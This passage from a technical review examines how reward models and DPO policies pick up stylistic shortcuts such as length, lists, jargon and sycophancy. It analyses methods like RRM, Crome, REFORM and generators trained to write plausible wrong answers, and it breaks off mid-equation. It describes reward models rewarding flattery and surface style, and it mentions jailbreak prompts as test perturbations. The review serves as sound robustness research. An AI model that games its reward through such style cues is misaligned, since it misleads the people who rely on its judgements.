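They also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was "salt water", one of the question's own wrong options. An irrelevant answer was a wrong option from another ARC question, such as "reduce the energy requirements". An unrelated answer came from a different benchmark, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses worked best, followed by irrelevant and then unrelated answers. Even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to 70%, above the 66% from correct answers alone. However, test writers had designed the near misses to be plausible, and the researchers did not select them by their likelihood under the model.

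The researchers then measured how each head's probabilities had changed on test questions. The positive head raised the likelihood of correct answers but hardly lowered that of the most plausible wrong ones. The negative head raised the likelihood of wrong answers and lowered that of correct ones, although it had never trained on a correct answer.

### How wrong options are written

The negative head may have learned how test writers phrase wrong options. If wrong options tend to be worded differently from right ones, the head could learn the pattern from a few hundred examples, and the score would then favour any option without it. HellaSwag is especially prone to this problem because its right endings come from real video descriptions and how-to guides, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. A head trained on the wrong endings could learn to recognise machine-written text, so the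 jump from 84.7% to 96.3% may have little to do with a better understanding of everyday activities.

Such cues exist in other multiple-choice tests. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba et al. (2021) examined Commonsense Explanation, in which a model reads a false statement and picks the best of three reasons why it makes no sense. They trained two language models on the answer options alone. The models reached 82.1% and 85.4% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The word "not" was the strongest cue to the correct answer. Hamdan and Yuret did not run an answer-only test on ARC or HellaSwag.

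The comparison of near misses with irrelevant negatives provides some evidence about ARC. Both sets were wrong options from ARC, so they contain the same clues about how test writers phrase wrong options. A head that had learned only those clues should have done equally well with either set. Near misses gave higher accuracy, so part of the gain must depend on how the answer relates to the question. There is no such comparison for HellaSwag.

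The 70% from unrelated answers needs a different explanation, since "is playing the piano" contains no information about ARC's wrong options. A head trained on arbitrary answers may learn to ignore the question, so its probabilities reflect only how common a phrase is. Subtracting the head's log-probability would then correct the original model's tendency to pick common phrases. If so, some of the benefit of negatives in this design comes from removing a bias unrelated to wrong answers.

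The Balanced COPA dataset removes answer-only cues by making every wrong option correct for another question. In one example from Kavumba and colleagues, the premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the more plausible cause is "I bleached the shirt", not "I patched the shirt". A second question keeps both options but changes the premise to say that the shirt no longer had a hole. A model that looks only at the options will get exactly one of the two questions right.

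When trained on the original COPA data, the language model RoBERTa-large scored 90.5% on questions with superficial cues and 83.9% on those without. When trained on the balanced data, it scored 90.0% and 88.1%. The balanced set was twice as large, which could explain some of the improvement, but the extra data did not help on questions with cues. Preference data could be balanced in the same way. If "Sydney" is the rejected answer for Australia's capital and the chosen answer for its largest city, a model that has only learned to score "Sydney" lower will get the second pair wrong.

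### A generator trained to be plausibly wrong

Instead of waiting for a policy to make convincing mistakes, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to produce them. They call its outputs plausible negative samples (PNS). They first trained a reward model to score correct maths solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the generator, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with a reversed reward:

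- 1 + 0.5 · r_rm + 0.5 · r_cot for a wrong answer in the right format;
- 0.5 · r_cot for a correct answer in the right format;
- −1 for any answer in the wrong format.

Here r_rm is the reward model's score, clipped, rounded and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and r_cot is a judge model's rating of the reasoning, also between 0 and 1. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore receives a reward between 1 and 2, and a correct one receives at most 0.5. The format rules require some reasoning followed by a boxed final answer, and a judge checks that the response contains actual mathematical steps. Without those rules, the generator could get the reward for being wrong by leaving out the answer.

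The reward model's scores for the resulting negatives were close to its scores for correct solutions. Turning one distribution of scores into the other would take an average shift of 1.12, compared with 3.70 for ordinary wrong answers. These negatives are therefore hard as measured by the reward gap. But the generator had trained against this reward model, so it may have learned to exploit the model's weaknesses as well as to reason more convincingly. The researchers did not report the probability that the policies being trained assigned to these answers.

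To test the components of the reward, Di and colleagues removed them one at a time, generated new negatives and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO:

| Negatives used for DPO | Average on five maths benchmarks | Average on two science benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Full reward | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| No requirement to be wrong | 26.99 | 49.76 |
| No format requirement | 31.54 | 55.65 |
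| No reward model score | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| Reward model score without rounding | 32.34 | 59.44 |

Dropping the requirement to be wrong hurt performance the most, presumably because many of the rejected responses were then correct, which makes them potential false negatives. Dropping the format requirement is more relevant to stylistic shortcuts, because those negatives could differ from the chosen responses in layout. Training on them left the model worse than it was without DPO. A shortcut based on format would have this effect, but so would poorer reasoning in the negatives, which the reward allowed once format no longer mattered. On maths, the model improved on its starting performance only when trained on negatives generated with the full reward.

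In the main experiment, the researchers started from three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. The chosen responses were each model's own correct answers. The rejected ones came either from the generator or from ordinary rejection sampling, which means sampling answers and keeping those that fail the check. These are the averages they report over seven benchmarks:

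| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO with PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

PNS improved the averages by 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points, or 1.2%, 1.7% and 1.0% in relative terms. These results do not support the paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning. Each reported average is also the sum of seven scores divided by eight. Dividing by seven gives gains of 0.52, 0.63 and 0.28 points, still far below two. The closest match to 2.03% is the gain of about 2.0 points from using PNS on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any reinforcement learning.

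The individual scores are mixed. PNS raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 11.00% to 14.67%, or from 33 to 44 correct answers over ten attempts at each of 30 problems. The model's score on the science benchmark ARC rose from 85.67% to 90.44%, but three of the other five scores fell. The paper gives no error ranges, and a half-point gain could disappear in a second run.

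The poor results with ordinary wrong answers are more striking, since that recipe usually takes both responses from the same model. The largest single drops were on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, where the 3B Qwen model fell from 32.32% to 21.21% and Llama fell from 30.81% to 21.21%, no better than guessing. Di and colleagues argue that these negatives are weak because they are too easy to tell apart from correct solutions. They also point out that rejection sampling treats a trivial formatting mistake like a serious reasoning error. If many of the wrong answers had formatting mistakes, the policies could have learned mostly about format, even if both responses came from the same model.

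PNS may introduce another kind of stylistic difference. When Llama is the model being trained, the chosen responses come from Llama and the rejected ones from a model derived from Qwen, so it could lower its loss by avoiding the Qwen model's phrasing. The format rules limit this somewhat, but responses with the same layout can still differ in wording and length. Di and colleagues measured accuracy, not reliance on style, so the experiment cannot show whether plausible negatives weakened a shortcut or introduced one.

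### Selecting pairs with a verifier

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) selects hard negatives from existing solutions. Its verifier, a program that combines several small models and symbolic checks, compares each maths solution with a reference and gives it six error scores. These cover meaning, missing or redundant steps, the order of steps, logical consistency, formulas and arithmetic, and the final answer. The solution's "wrongness" is a weighted sum of the six scores.

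In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and gives $8.00 in change instead of $9.20. The verifier scores this solution 1.0 for the wrong final answer, 0.41 for the contradiction between steps and no more than 0.12 for anything else. With the paper's weights, the wrongness comes to 0.37.

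Starting from about 600,000 solutions, Lu and colleagues discarded the nearly perfect and the hopeless ones. They kept about 10,000 pairs in which the negative had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a high score for structure or logic. For comparison, they trained the same models on randomly selected pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. All three models have 1.5 billion parameters:

| Starting model | MATH: before DPO | Random pairs | Selected pairs | GSM8K: before DPO | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
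|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned on maths | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

The selected pairs did better in every case, by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. These are averages over several training runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 points or less, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Both sets of pairs came from the same pool of solutions, which makes this a fairer test of selection than comparing PNS with ordinary wrong answers.

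But the two conditions differed in more than the hardness of the negatives. Lu and colleagues also gave the selected pairs different weights in the loss, starting from

wrongness + (1 − confidence) + perplexity/100.

Perplexity is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the per-token log-likelihood, so it is high when the model finds a solution unlikely. The researchers looked for negatives that the model was confident about, but their weights favour solutions with high perplexity. Perplexity in their data typically ranged from 5 to 150, which adds between 0.05 and 1.5 to the weighting sum, whereas wrongness can vary by only 0.4 among the selected negatives. They then limited each pair's weight to twice the average. The experiment did not separate the effect of the weights from that of the selection.

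The pool came from a model with seven billion parameters, so the solutions that passed the verifier are not necessarily mistakes that the smaller policies would make. Selection may also have introduced a length cue, because negatives chosen for missing or redundant steps can differ systematically in length from the chosen solutions. In the notebook example, the correct solution has four steps and the wrong one has five. Lu and colleagues do not report the lengths, and they measured only accuracy on the two benchmarks.

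### Natural and empty passages

A study of a simpler task shows how a harder negative can remove one shortcut and leave another. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell whether a passage contains the answer to a question, using a language model's internal activations after it has processed both. One natural negative paired a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. The easy version kept the question and the label but left the passage blank. Both versions used the same positive examples.

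A classifier trained with blank passages can do well in training just by detecting whether there is any text, which is useless when every test question comes with a passage. The researchers therefore adjusted the predicted probabilities of both classifiers on the same set of natural examples, which would correct a misplaced decision threshold. After this adjustment, classifiers trained with natural negatives still had a higher AUROC on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 than those trained with blank passages, at 0.947 against 0.923 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 against 0.904 on Gemma-2-9B. The kind of negative had changed how the classifiers ranked the examples, which moving the threshold cannot do.

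The advantage depended on which layer of the language model the classifier read and on how the researchers fitted the classifier. For example, with a simpler method that uses only the difference between the average activations for the two labels, blank passages worked slightly better in some settings.

On a second dataset, RepLiQA, the researchers also trained a classifier on only the word counts of the question and the passage. Natural negatives also reduced its Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, from 0.099 to 0.041. Its test accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was 95.3%, higher than that of either classifier that used a language model's activations.

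With blank passages, the classifier could learn from word counts only whether there was a passage. With natural passages, it could learn a relationship between word counts and labels in RepLiQA that predicts the test labels well without any understanding of the passage. On SQuAD, classifiers using only surface features did hardly better than chance, so the improvement there must have come from something else. These classifiers are not preference models, but the RepLiQA result shows that higher accuracy after training on harder negatives does not prove that a model relies less on surface features.

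### What random negatives teach

Responses to other prompts are among the easiest negatives, yet they can weaken a reward model's preference for style. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used them in *RRM* to train what they call a robust reward model. They distinguish how well a response meets the needs of its prompt from "artifacts", such as length or bold text, that are visible without the prompt. In ordinary preference data, both responses are on topic, so a reward model can ignore the prompt and score responses by their artifacts.

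The method adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other randomly picked prompts, making six responses in all. These form 15 possible pairs for the original prompt, including the original pair. Eight pairs match a response to the original prompt with a response to another prompt, and the method always labels the on-topic response as chosen. In the remaining six, both responses are off topic, and the method labels the pair a tie.

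In the earlier example, 90% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones have lists, so guessing from lists is 80% accurate on the original pairs. In the eight mixed pairs, each side contains equal numbers of originally chosen and originally rejected responses, so lists appear in 60% of the responses on both sides and the guess is 50% accurate. Over the nine pairs with a winner, its accuracy is about 53%. The six ties also discourage any preference for lists. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on this data removes the causal link from artifacts to the preference label. That claim is too strong, because the added pairs weaken the shortcut but the original pairs remain in the data and still reward a preference for lists.

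A reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it scored 80.61% on the benchmark RewardBench with ordinary training and 84.15% with the added pairs. The researchers also used each reward model to train a DPO policy. The policy from the model trained on the added pairs scored 8.31 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 7.27 for the other policy, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.49%, compared with 33.46%. Because this win rate adjusts for length, the large difference fits the idea that the ordinary reward model had been rewarding length. But the method adds random negatives and ties at the same time, so these results cannot show how much each contributed.

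In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without preference labels. They cut web pages about mathematics into passages of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 tokens of each as the prompt. The remaining 1,024 tokens were the chosen response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same batch were the negatives. A batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 pairs. All the continuations have the same length, so length cannot predict the label.

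This arrangement also balances every other feature that is visible without the prompt. Take two passages from a batch. Continuation A is chosen over B for A's prompt, and B is chosen over A for B's prompt. A model that ignores the prompt gets one of these pairs right and the other wrong, as in Balanced COPA. In the small reward model with a content weight a and a style weight b, let content now stand for a match with the prompt. If A has s more formatting devices than B, the two pairs have the differences (1, s) and (1, −s), and their combined loss is

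−log σ(a + b·s) − log σ(a − b·s).

For any value of a, this is lowest at b = 0. The pairs therefore pull a general preference for formatting toward zero, as evenly labelled ties do, even when the negative is plainly off topic. They don't remove stylistic cues that depend on the prompt, so a model could still learn that a passage with a certain notation or tone usually continues in that notation or tone.

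Training on 11 million tokens raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B by up to 7.7 percentage points on RewardBench 2, with gains of 16.1 points on the maths subset and 5.4 on safety. Accuracy started low, at an average of about 26% for untrained reward models of this kind with a randomly initialised scoring layer, and the trained model reached 36.2%. The overall gain grew with the number of negatives per prompt, from 1.0 point with batches of 8 to 6.7 with batches of 16 and 7.7 with batches of 32.

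Fan and colleagues also trained the policy Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a larger reward model of this kind, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. Accuracy still rose to 39.9% when they used the reward model as it was before training on web text, so most of the improvement did not depend on what the reward model had learned from the web pages.

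The 7.7-point gain came from passages that could end mid-sentence. When the researchers cut the text only at the ends of sentences, the gain was 0.8 points. They attribute the larger gain to harder negatives. Cutting anywhere keeps neighbouring passages from the same web page together in a batch, so the wrong continuations tend to share the right one's topic, vocabulary and layout. Cutting at sentence ends discards many passages, so each batch comes from more varied sources.

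This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how similar the negatives were, and the two versions also differ in where the passages are cut. If a prompt stops in the middle of a sentence, the right continuation has to complete it grammatically, which gives the model a cue that it doesn't get from complete sentences. Testing hardness alone would require changing which passages share a batch while keeping the cuts in the same places.

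Off-topic negatives cannot teach a reward model to rank the Canberra sentence above the Sydney one, since both are relevant to the question. The 16.1-point gain in maths suggests that the web-text models learned something beyond relevance, perhaps from neighbouring passages with similar topics and different calculations. But the maths subset of RewardBench 2 is an imperfect test of this. Ravuru and Srivastava found that an offer to solve the problem step by step strongly predicted the chosen response in that subset, so a reward model could gain accuracy there by learning to recognise the style of a worked solution.

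## Experiments with wrong answers rewritten to keep the style

Instead of waiting for a policy to make a convincing mistake, developers can instruct a language model to introduce one important error into a good response while keeping its length, format and tone. The error might be a wrong fact, a faulty step in a calculation or a violated constraint from the prompt. The original and the altered copy form a counterfactual pair, in which ideally only the chosen attribute differs.

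The smallest such edit to the Canberra sentence replaces one word and gives "The capital of Australia is Sydney, an inland city in the Australian Capital Territory." The style is identical, but the sentence now gets Sydney's location wrong too, so a model could rank the pair correctly knowing only that Sydney is on the coast. A more careful rewriter would also change the description to fit Sydney, which gives the usual Sydney sentence.

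The reverse edit changes the style and keeps the content, as in "Great question! The capital of Australia is **Canberra**, an inland city in the Australian Capital Territory." This version and the original make a tied pair. If the rewriter restyles the Sydney sentence in the same way and the plain Canberra sentence is the chosen response, the two make a style-reversed pair.

### The causal picture behind Crome

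Crome, short for "causally robust reward modeling", combines damaged answers with tied pairs. Its developers, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from a diagram of what causes what. An answer A to a prompt Q has causal attributes C(A), such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes:

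R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A)).

Style can still predict the reward, because a writer's habits may affect both the style and the quality of an answer. The researchers assume that the link between causal attributes and reward would hold if the labellers or the models writing the answers changed, but that the link between style and reward might not.

This approach doesn't require a list of spurious attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, lists five causal attributes for each prompt, and all the edits target those. The line between content and style therefore depends on which attributes Gemini lists. For example, when a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, one of the attributes was conciseness. That may be reasonable for this request, but some edits therefore change length on purpose.

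### Upgraded, degraded and neutral pairs

Gemini rewrites chosen responses to make them worse on one attribute. The original stays the chosen response, and the degraded version is a hard negative like the edited Sydney sentence. Gemini also rewrites rejected responses to make them better on one attribute. In these pairs, the improved version is the chosen response and the original is the negative.

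A neutral pair takes two answers to one prompt, places them under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. The Canberra and Sydney sentences, for instance, are equally useless to somebody who asked how to boil an egg. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a neutral pair is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero. All other pairs use the Bradley-Terry loss.

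Neutral pairs partly correct for side effects of the edits. If Gemini makes an answer more formal whenever it degrades it, formality will predict the rejected response. Labelling the same two texts a tie under an unrelated prompt discourages the reward model from penalising formality in general. But the model also reads the prompt, so it could penalise formality only under relevant prompts and still fit both kinds of pair. Srivastava and colleagues say the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model that learned this would still favour bullet points in nearly every comparison that matters.

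The researchers began with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and generated roughly 20 times as many new ones. They kept a new pair only if a reward model trained on the original data gave a probability more than 0.2 away from the label. For an edited pair, this meant the model had to give the better response a probability below 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap below about 1.39. These pairs are therefore hard as measured by the reward gap. The final dataset was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

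An earlier version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), includes a theorem about how well edited pairs reveal the true reward. It assumes yes-or-no attributes and a reward that depends on causal attributes singly and in twos. With k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m edited pairs, the error in the estimated weights θ̂ is, with high probability, at most

‖θ̂ − θ‖₂ ≤ c · ‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/k + √(8 · log(k + ℓ) / m)),

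where c is a constant and θ_rest contains all but the largest of the true weights θ. Because ℓ appears only inside a logarithm, even thousands of spurious attributes add little to the bound.

Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real reward models. The first is that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, although neutral pairs are meant to repair exactly that side effect. The second is that, of all the reward functions that fit the pairs, training finds the one with the smallest weights. Terms that involve only style cancel in an edited pair, so the pairs don't determine their weights, and the smallest-weights rule sets them to zero. Ordinary training has no such rule, so an existing style weight can remain.

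### What Crome changed

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, the method that adds responses written for other prompts. They trained two types of reward model from Gemma-2-9B-IT. One reads both responses together and picks the better one, and the other scores each response separately.

| Type and training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard subset | Safety subset | Reasoning subset | reWordBench |
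|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both, ordinary | 81.22% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 59.97% |
| Reads both, RRM | 82.54% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 64.68% |
| Reads both, Crome | 87.84% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 72.71% |
| Scores each, ordinary | 79.14% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% | 61.48% |
| Scores each, RRM | 83.46% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% | 65.69% |
| Scores each, Crome | 85.46% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% | 69.81% |

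The RewardBench figures are averages over three training runs and varied little between runs. Crome's largest gains were in safety, but its scoring model did worse than RRM's on Chat-Hard. With two smaller base models, Crome beat RRM on the RewardBench average by 1.1 to 5.5 points.

reWordBench, which measures accuracy after changes that should not affect which response is better, comes closest to testing reliance on style. Among reward models that read both responses, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, by 9.1 points on average. Without the four tests that put a jailbreak prompt (a text meant to get around safety training) before the request, the average gain would be about 4.2 points. In one clear test of style, the researchers swapped the LaTeX box and the "# Answer" heading that reveal the label in RewardBench's maths pairs, and Crome's gain was 24.5 points. But when they appended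 the losing code snippet to the winning one and vice versa, Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM.

They also tested for length bias using the RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was shorter. When it was at least 100 tokens shorter, accuracy was 63.54% for ordinary training, 67.74% for RRM and 83.24% for Crome. This is strong evidence against a simple preference for long answers. But a reward model that had learned to prefer short answers would also do well on these pairs, as would one that had mainly improved on safety prompts, if the correct response to those is often a brief refusal.

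The change in length was much smaller in DPO policies trained with the reward models. The average answer length on AlpacaEval was 3,445 with Crome, 3,572 with the ordinary reward model and 3,774 with RRM. The length-controlled win rate was 59.9% with Crome, 52.4% with the ordinary reward model and 56.2% with RRM, so the answers seem to have improved in ways other than length.

When Gemini judged the RewardBench pairs itself, it scored 84.96%, about three points below the Crome model trained on its edits, so simply copying Gemini's judgement does not explain Crome's results. Extra data does not explain them either, because giving RRM 50% more data left its accuracy almost unchanged.

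### Edited pairs with and without neutral pairs

To find out what the neutral pairs contributed, Srivastava and colleagues removed or replaced them. One replacement was a tie between a response and its paraphrase. Another, the aligned tie, rewrote the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style. The sloppy reply about beaches might become "its canberra, the inland one tho". The table shows the difference from RRM in percentage points:

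| Pairs added to the original data | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Edited, and ties under unrelated prompts | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Edited, and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Edited, and aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Edited, with unrelated-prompt and aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

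On RewardBench, two of the four versions with neutral pairs did slightly worse than edited pairs alone, so these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that every version with neutral pairs beats the one without them. Ties under unrelated prompts, the standard choice in Crome, produced almost all of their gain on Chat-Hard and lowered the reWordBench score by about a point. Aligned ties improved robustness the most, perhaps because they keep the prompt relevant, so a reward model can't satisfy them by ignoring style only when an answer is off topic.

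Edited pairs alone produced nearly all the gains in safety and reasoning and most of the gain in robustness. This is better evidence for hard negatives than most of the experiments that sampled mistakes from a policy. It is still not a clean test, because the edited pairs include both upgraded and degraded responses, and the ablations don't separate the two. No version added neutral pairs without edited ones, either.

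In another test, the researchers edited answers along emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice instead of the five causal attributes. RewardBench accuracy was clearly lower than with Crome, so rewriting along just any five attributes is not enough.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Crome's edits damage or improve content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited style instead, to measure and then correct five biases: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

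For each bias, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, then rewrite it to add the feature. Any rewriting might leave traces, so GPT-4o also rewrote the new version to take the feature out again, and the researchers compared these last two texts. Both had been through the rewriter. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers calculated two rates:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the biased version;

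miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

People may also prefer the biased version, so a high skew is not necessarily a fault. Even when a model and people have similar skews, they may disagree on individual pairs. If both prefer the biased version in 50 of 100 pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none.

The study tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data. On average, they preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all five biases, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, including more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at around 15%, because people liked the lists about as often as the models did, so the 89.5% is a poor example of reward model error. Three language models acting as judges showed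 a different weakness, preferring the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the disagreement comes from the human votes. For length, the annotators' agreement score was 71.9%, where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. The annotators were therefore unanimous on only about one pair in six, so even a good model would often disagree with the majority. For vagueness, the three annotators were the researchers, and they were unanimous on more than half the pairs.

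Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs to look for a cause. When only one response was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the edited test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that training amplifies small imbalances in the data. But the imbalance for jargon is very small, and they did not train a model on balanced data, so the bias could also have come from the underlying language models.

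### Training against the biases

The correction uses style-reversed pairs. From the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and GPT-4o added it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned the existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per bias, including some ordinary ones for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

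| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement is convincing only for jargon and vagueness, where the interval for miscalibration excludes zero. For structure and sycophancy, miscalibration may have risen. The reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery somewhat weaker, so there was no excess to remove. Training on style-reversed pairs lowers a style weight whether or not it was too high, as in the small reward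 model.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the skew for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people, and the skew for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, compared with 20.9% for people. RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9% on average.

### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

Both methods so far need a person or a language model to name the attributes to edit. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which uses the reward model to find that model's mistakes. REFORM looks for good responses that score below the original rejected response and bad responses that score above the original chosen one. The bad responses are hard negatives with a reward gap below zero.

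The search writes new responses from scratch, one token at a time. For a bad response, it uses a policy π⁻ trained on preference data with the labels reversed. At each step it takes the k most likely next tokens and picks the token t with the highest value of

r(x, y + t) + α · log π⁻(t | x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the text so far, r the reward model's score and α a weight that keeps the text fluent. For a good response, it uses a normally trained policy and looks for low scores instead.

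Pathmanathan and Huang ran this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which were the easiest pairs for the reward model. They kept the responses that the reward model misjudged, paired each with the original response with the opposite label (chosen or rejected), and trained a new model on the enlarged dataset. On HH-RLHF, the dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas RRM used 340,296.

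REFORM, RRM and ordinary training were then tested on responses changed in four ways: adding unnecessary length, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words and capitalising them. Accuracy fell less on average for REFORM than for the other two, though REFORM did slightly worse with capital letters. On unchanged pairs, its accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69%, and on a second safety dataset it fell from 68.75% to 67.01%. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these losses amount to three and nine pairs, so they could be due to chance. The larger drawback is the extra computation, because the search needs two policies and a reward score for every candidate token.

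REFORM's search does not preserve the style of the original response. It can therefore correct stylistic mistakes, such as a high score for a long-winded harmful answer, but its pairs may also introduce new differences in style. Of the four changes in the test, only added length resembles the usual shortcuts.

### Traces, side effects and unlikely mistakes

A rewriting model adds its own stylistic patterns. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of the texts it rewrites and 10% of other texts. If it rewrites only rejected responses, using that phrase to guess which response was rejected is 75% accurate by the accuracy formula. Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs have this weakness. In their test pairs, both texts come from the rewriter, so a general penalty on GPT-4o's rewriting should not have produced the improvement, though the reward models may still have learned one.

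Crome's design partly protects against a reward model using the rewriter's style as a shortcut, though the paper does not emphasise this. The rewritten answer is the better one in upgraded pairs and the worse one in degraded pairs, so with equal numbers of each, a phrase typical of Gemini's rewrites would appear equally often in preferred and rejected answers. The balance is imperfect if the filter removes more of one kind of pair, or if Gemini writes differently when it makes an answer worse. REFORM also adds generated responses to both sides, but the bad ones come from a separate policy whose writing a reward model might learn to recognise.

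Edits also change more than intended. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, a rewrite meant to make an answer about language research vaguer also split it into points with headings such as "Data Utilization". The reward model preferred that version, possibly because of its structure. In another example, the longer version of an answer about exercise also contains new details and more technical words. A second rewrite that removes the intended feature does not solve this problem if it also removes the headings or the technical words.

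Srivastava and colleagues had a language model check that each edit changed its target attribute. They acknowledge that edits can also change stylistic features, and they found on inspection that the aligned rewrites did not fully match the content of the chosen response. The 2025 version of the paper lists the accuracy of the edits as a limitation. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judge whether the generated responses were still good or bad as intended, and used a small language model to check their fluency. These checks can catch a wrong label or garbled text, but not a consistent difference in style.

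Editing may also introduce a mistake that no policy would make. Hardly any model would write that Sydney is an inland city in the Australian Capital Territory, so learning to reject that sentence may not help with the mistakes policies actually make. Crome's filter selects for a small reward gap, which doesn't guarantee that a policy is likely to generate the text. REFORM stays closer to a policy's own writing because it picks from likely tokens, but its bad responses come from a policy trained to prefer the worse answer.

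None of the three papers' main experiments compares edited mistakes with a policy's own mistakes. Crome's results test this indirectly, by having the reward models choose among answers that Gemma-2-9B-IT had written itself. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases, worse in 21.9%, and tied in the rest. GPT-4 has stylistic biases of its own, so the GSM8K result is more reliable, because maths answers are either right or wrong. On GSM8K, Crome chose correct answers slightly but consistently more often than the other two reward models.

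## How training losses handle pairs that are nearly alike

When a rewriter changes only a few words, the chosen and rejected responses are nearly alike, and a reward model trained on them may hardly change. A policy trained on them with DPO may become less likely to give the chosen response.

### The size of a reward model's update

A reward model's final layer multiplies the representation h of a prompt and response by a list of weights w and adds a constant b, so the score is r = w · h + b. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair becomes

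−log σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)),

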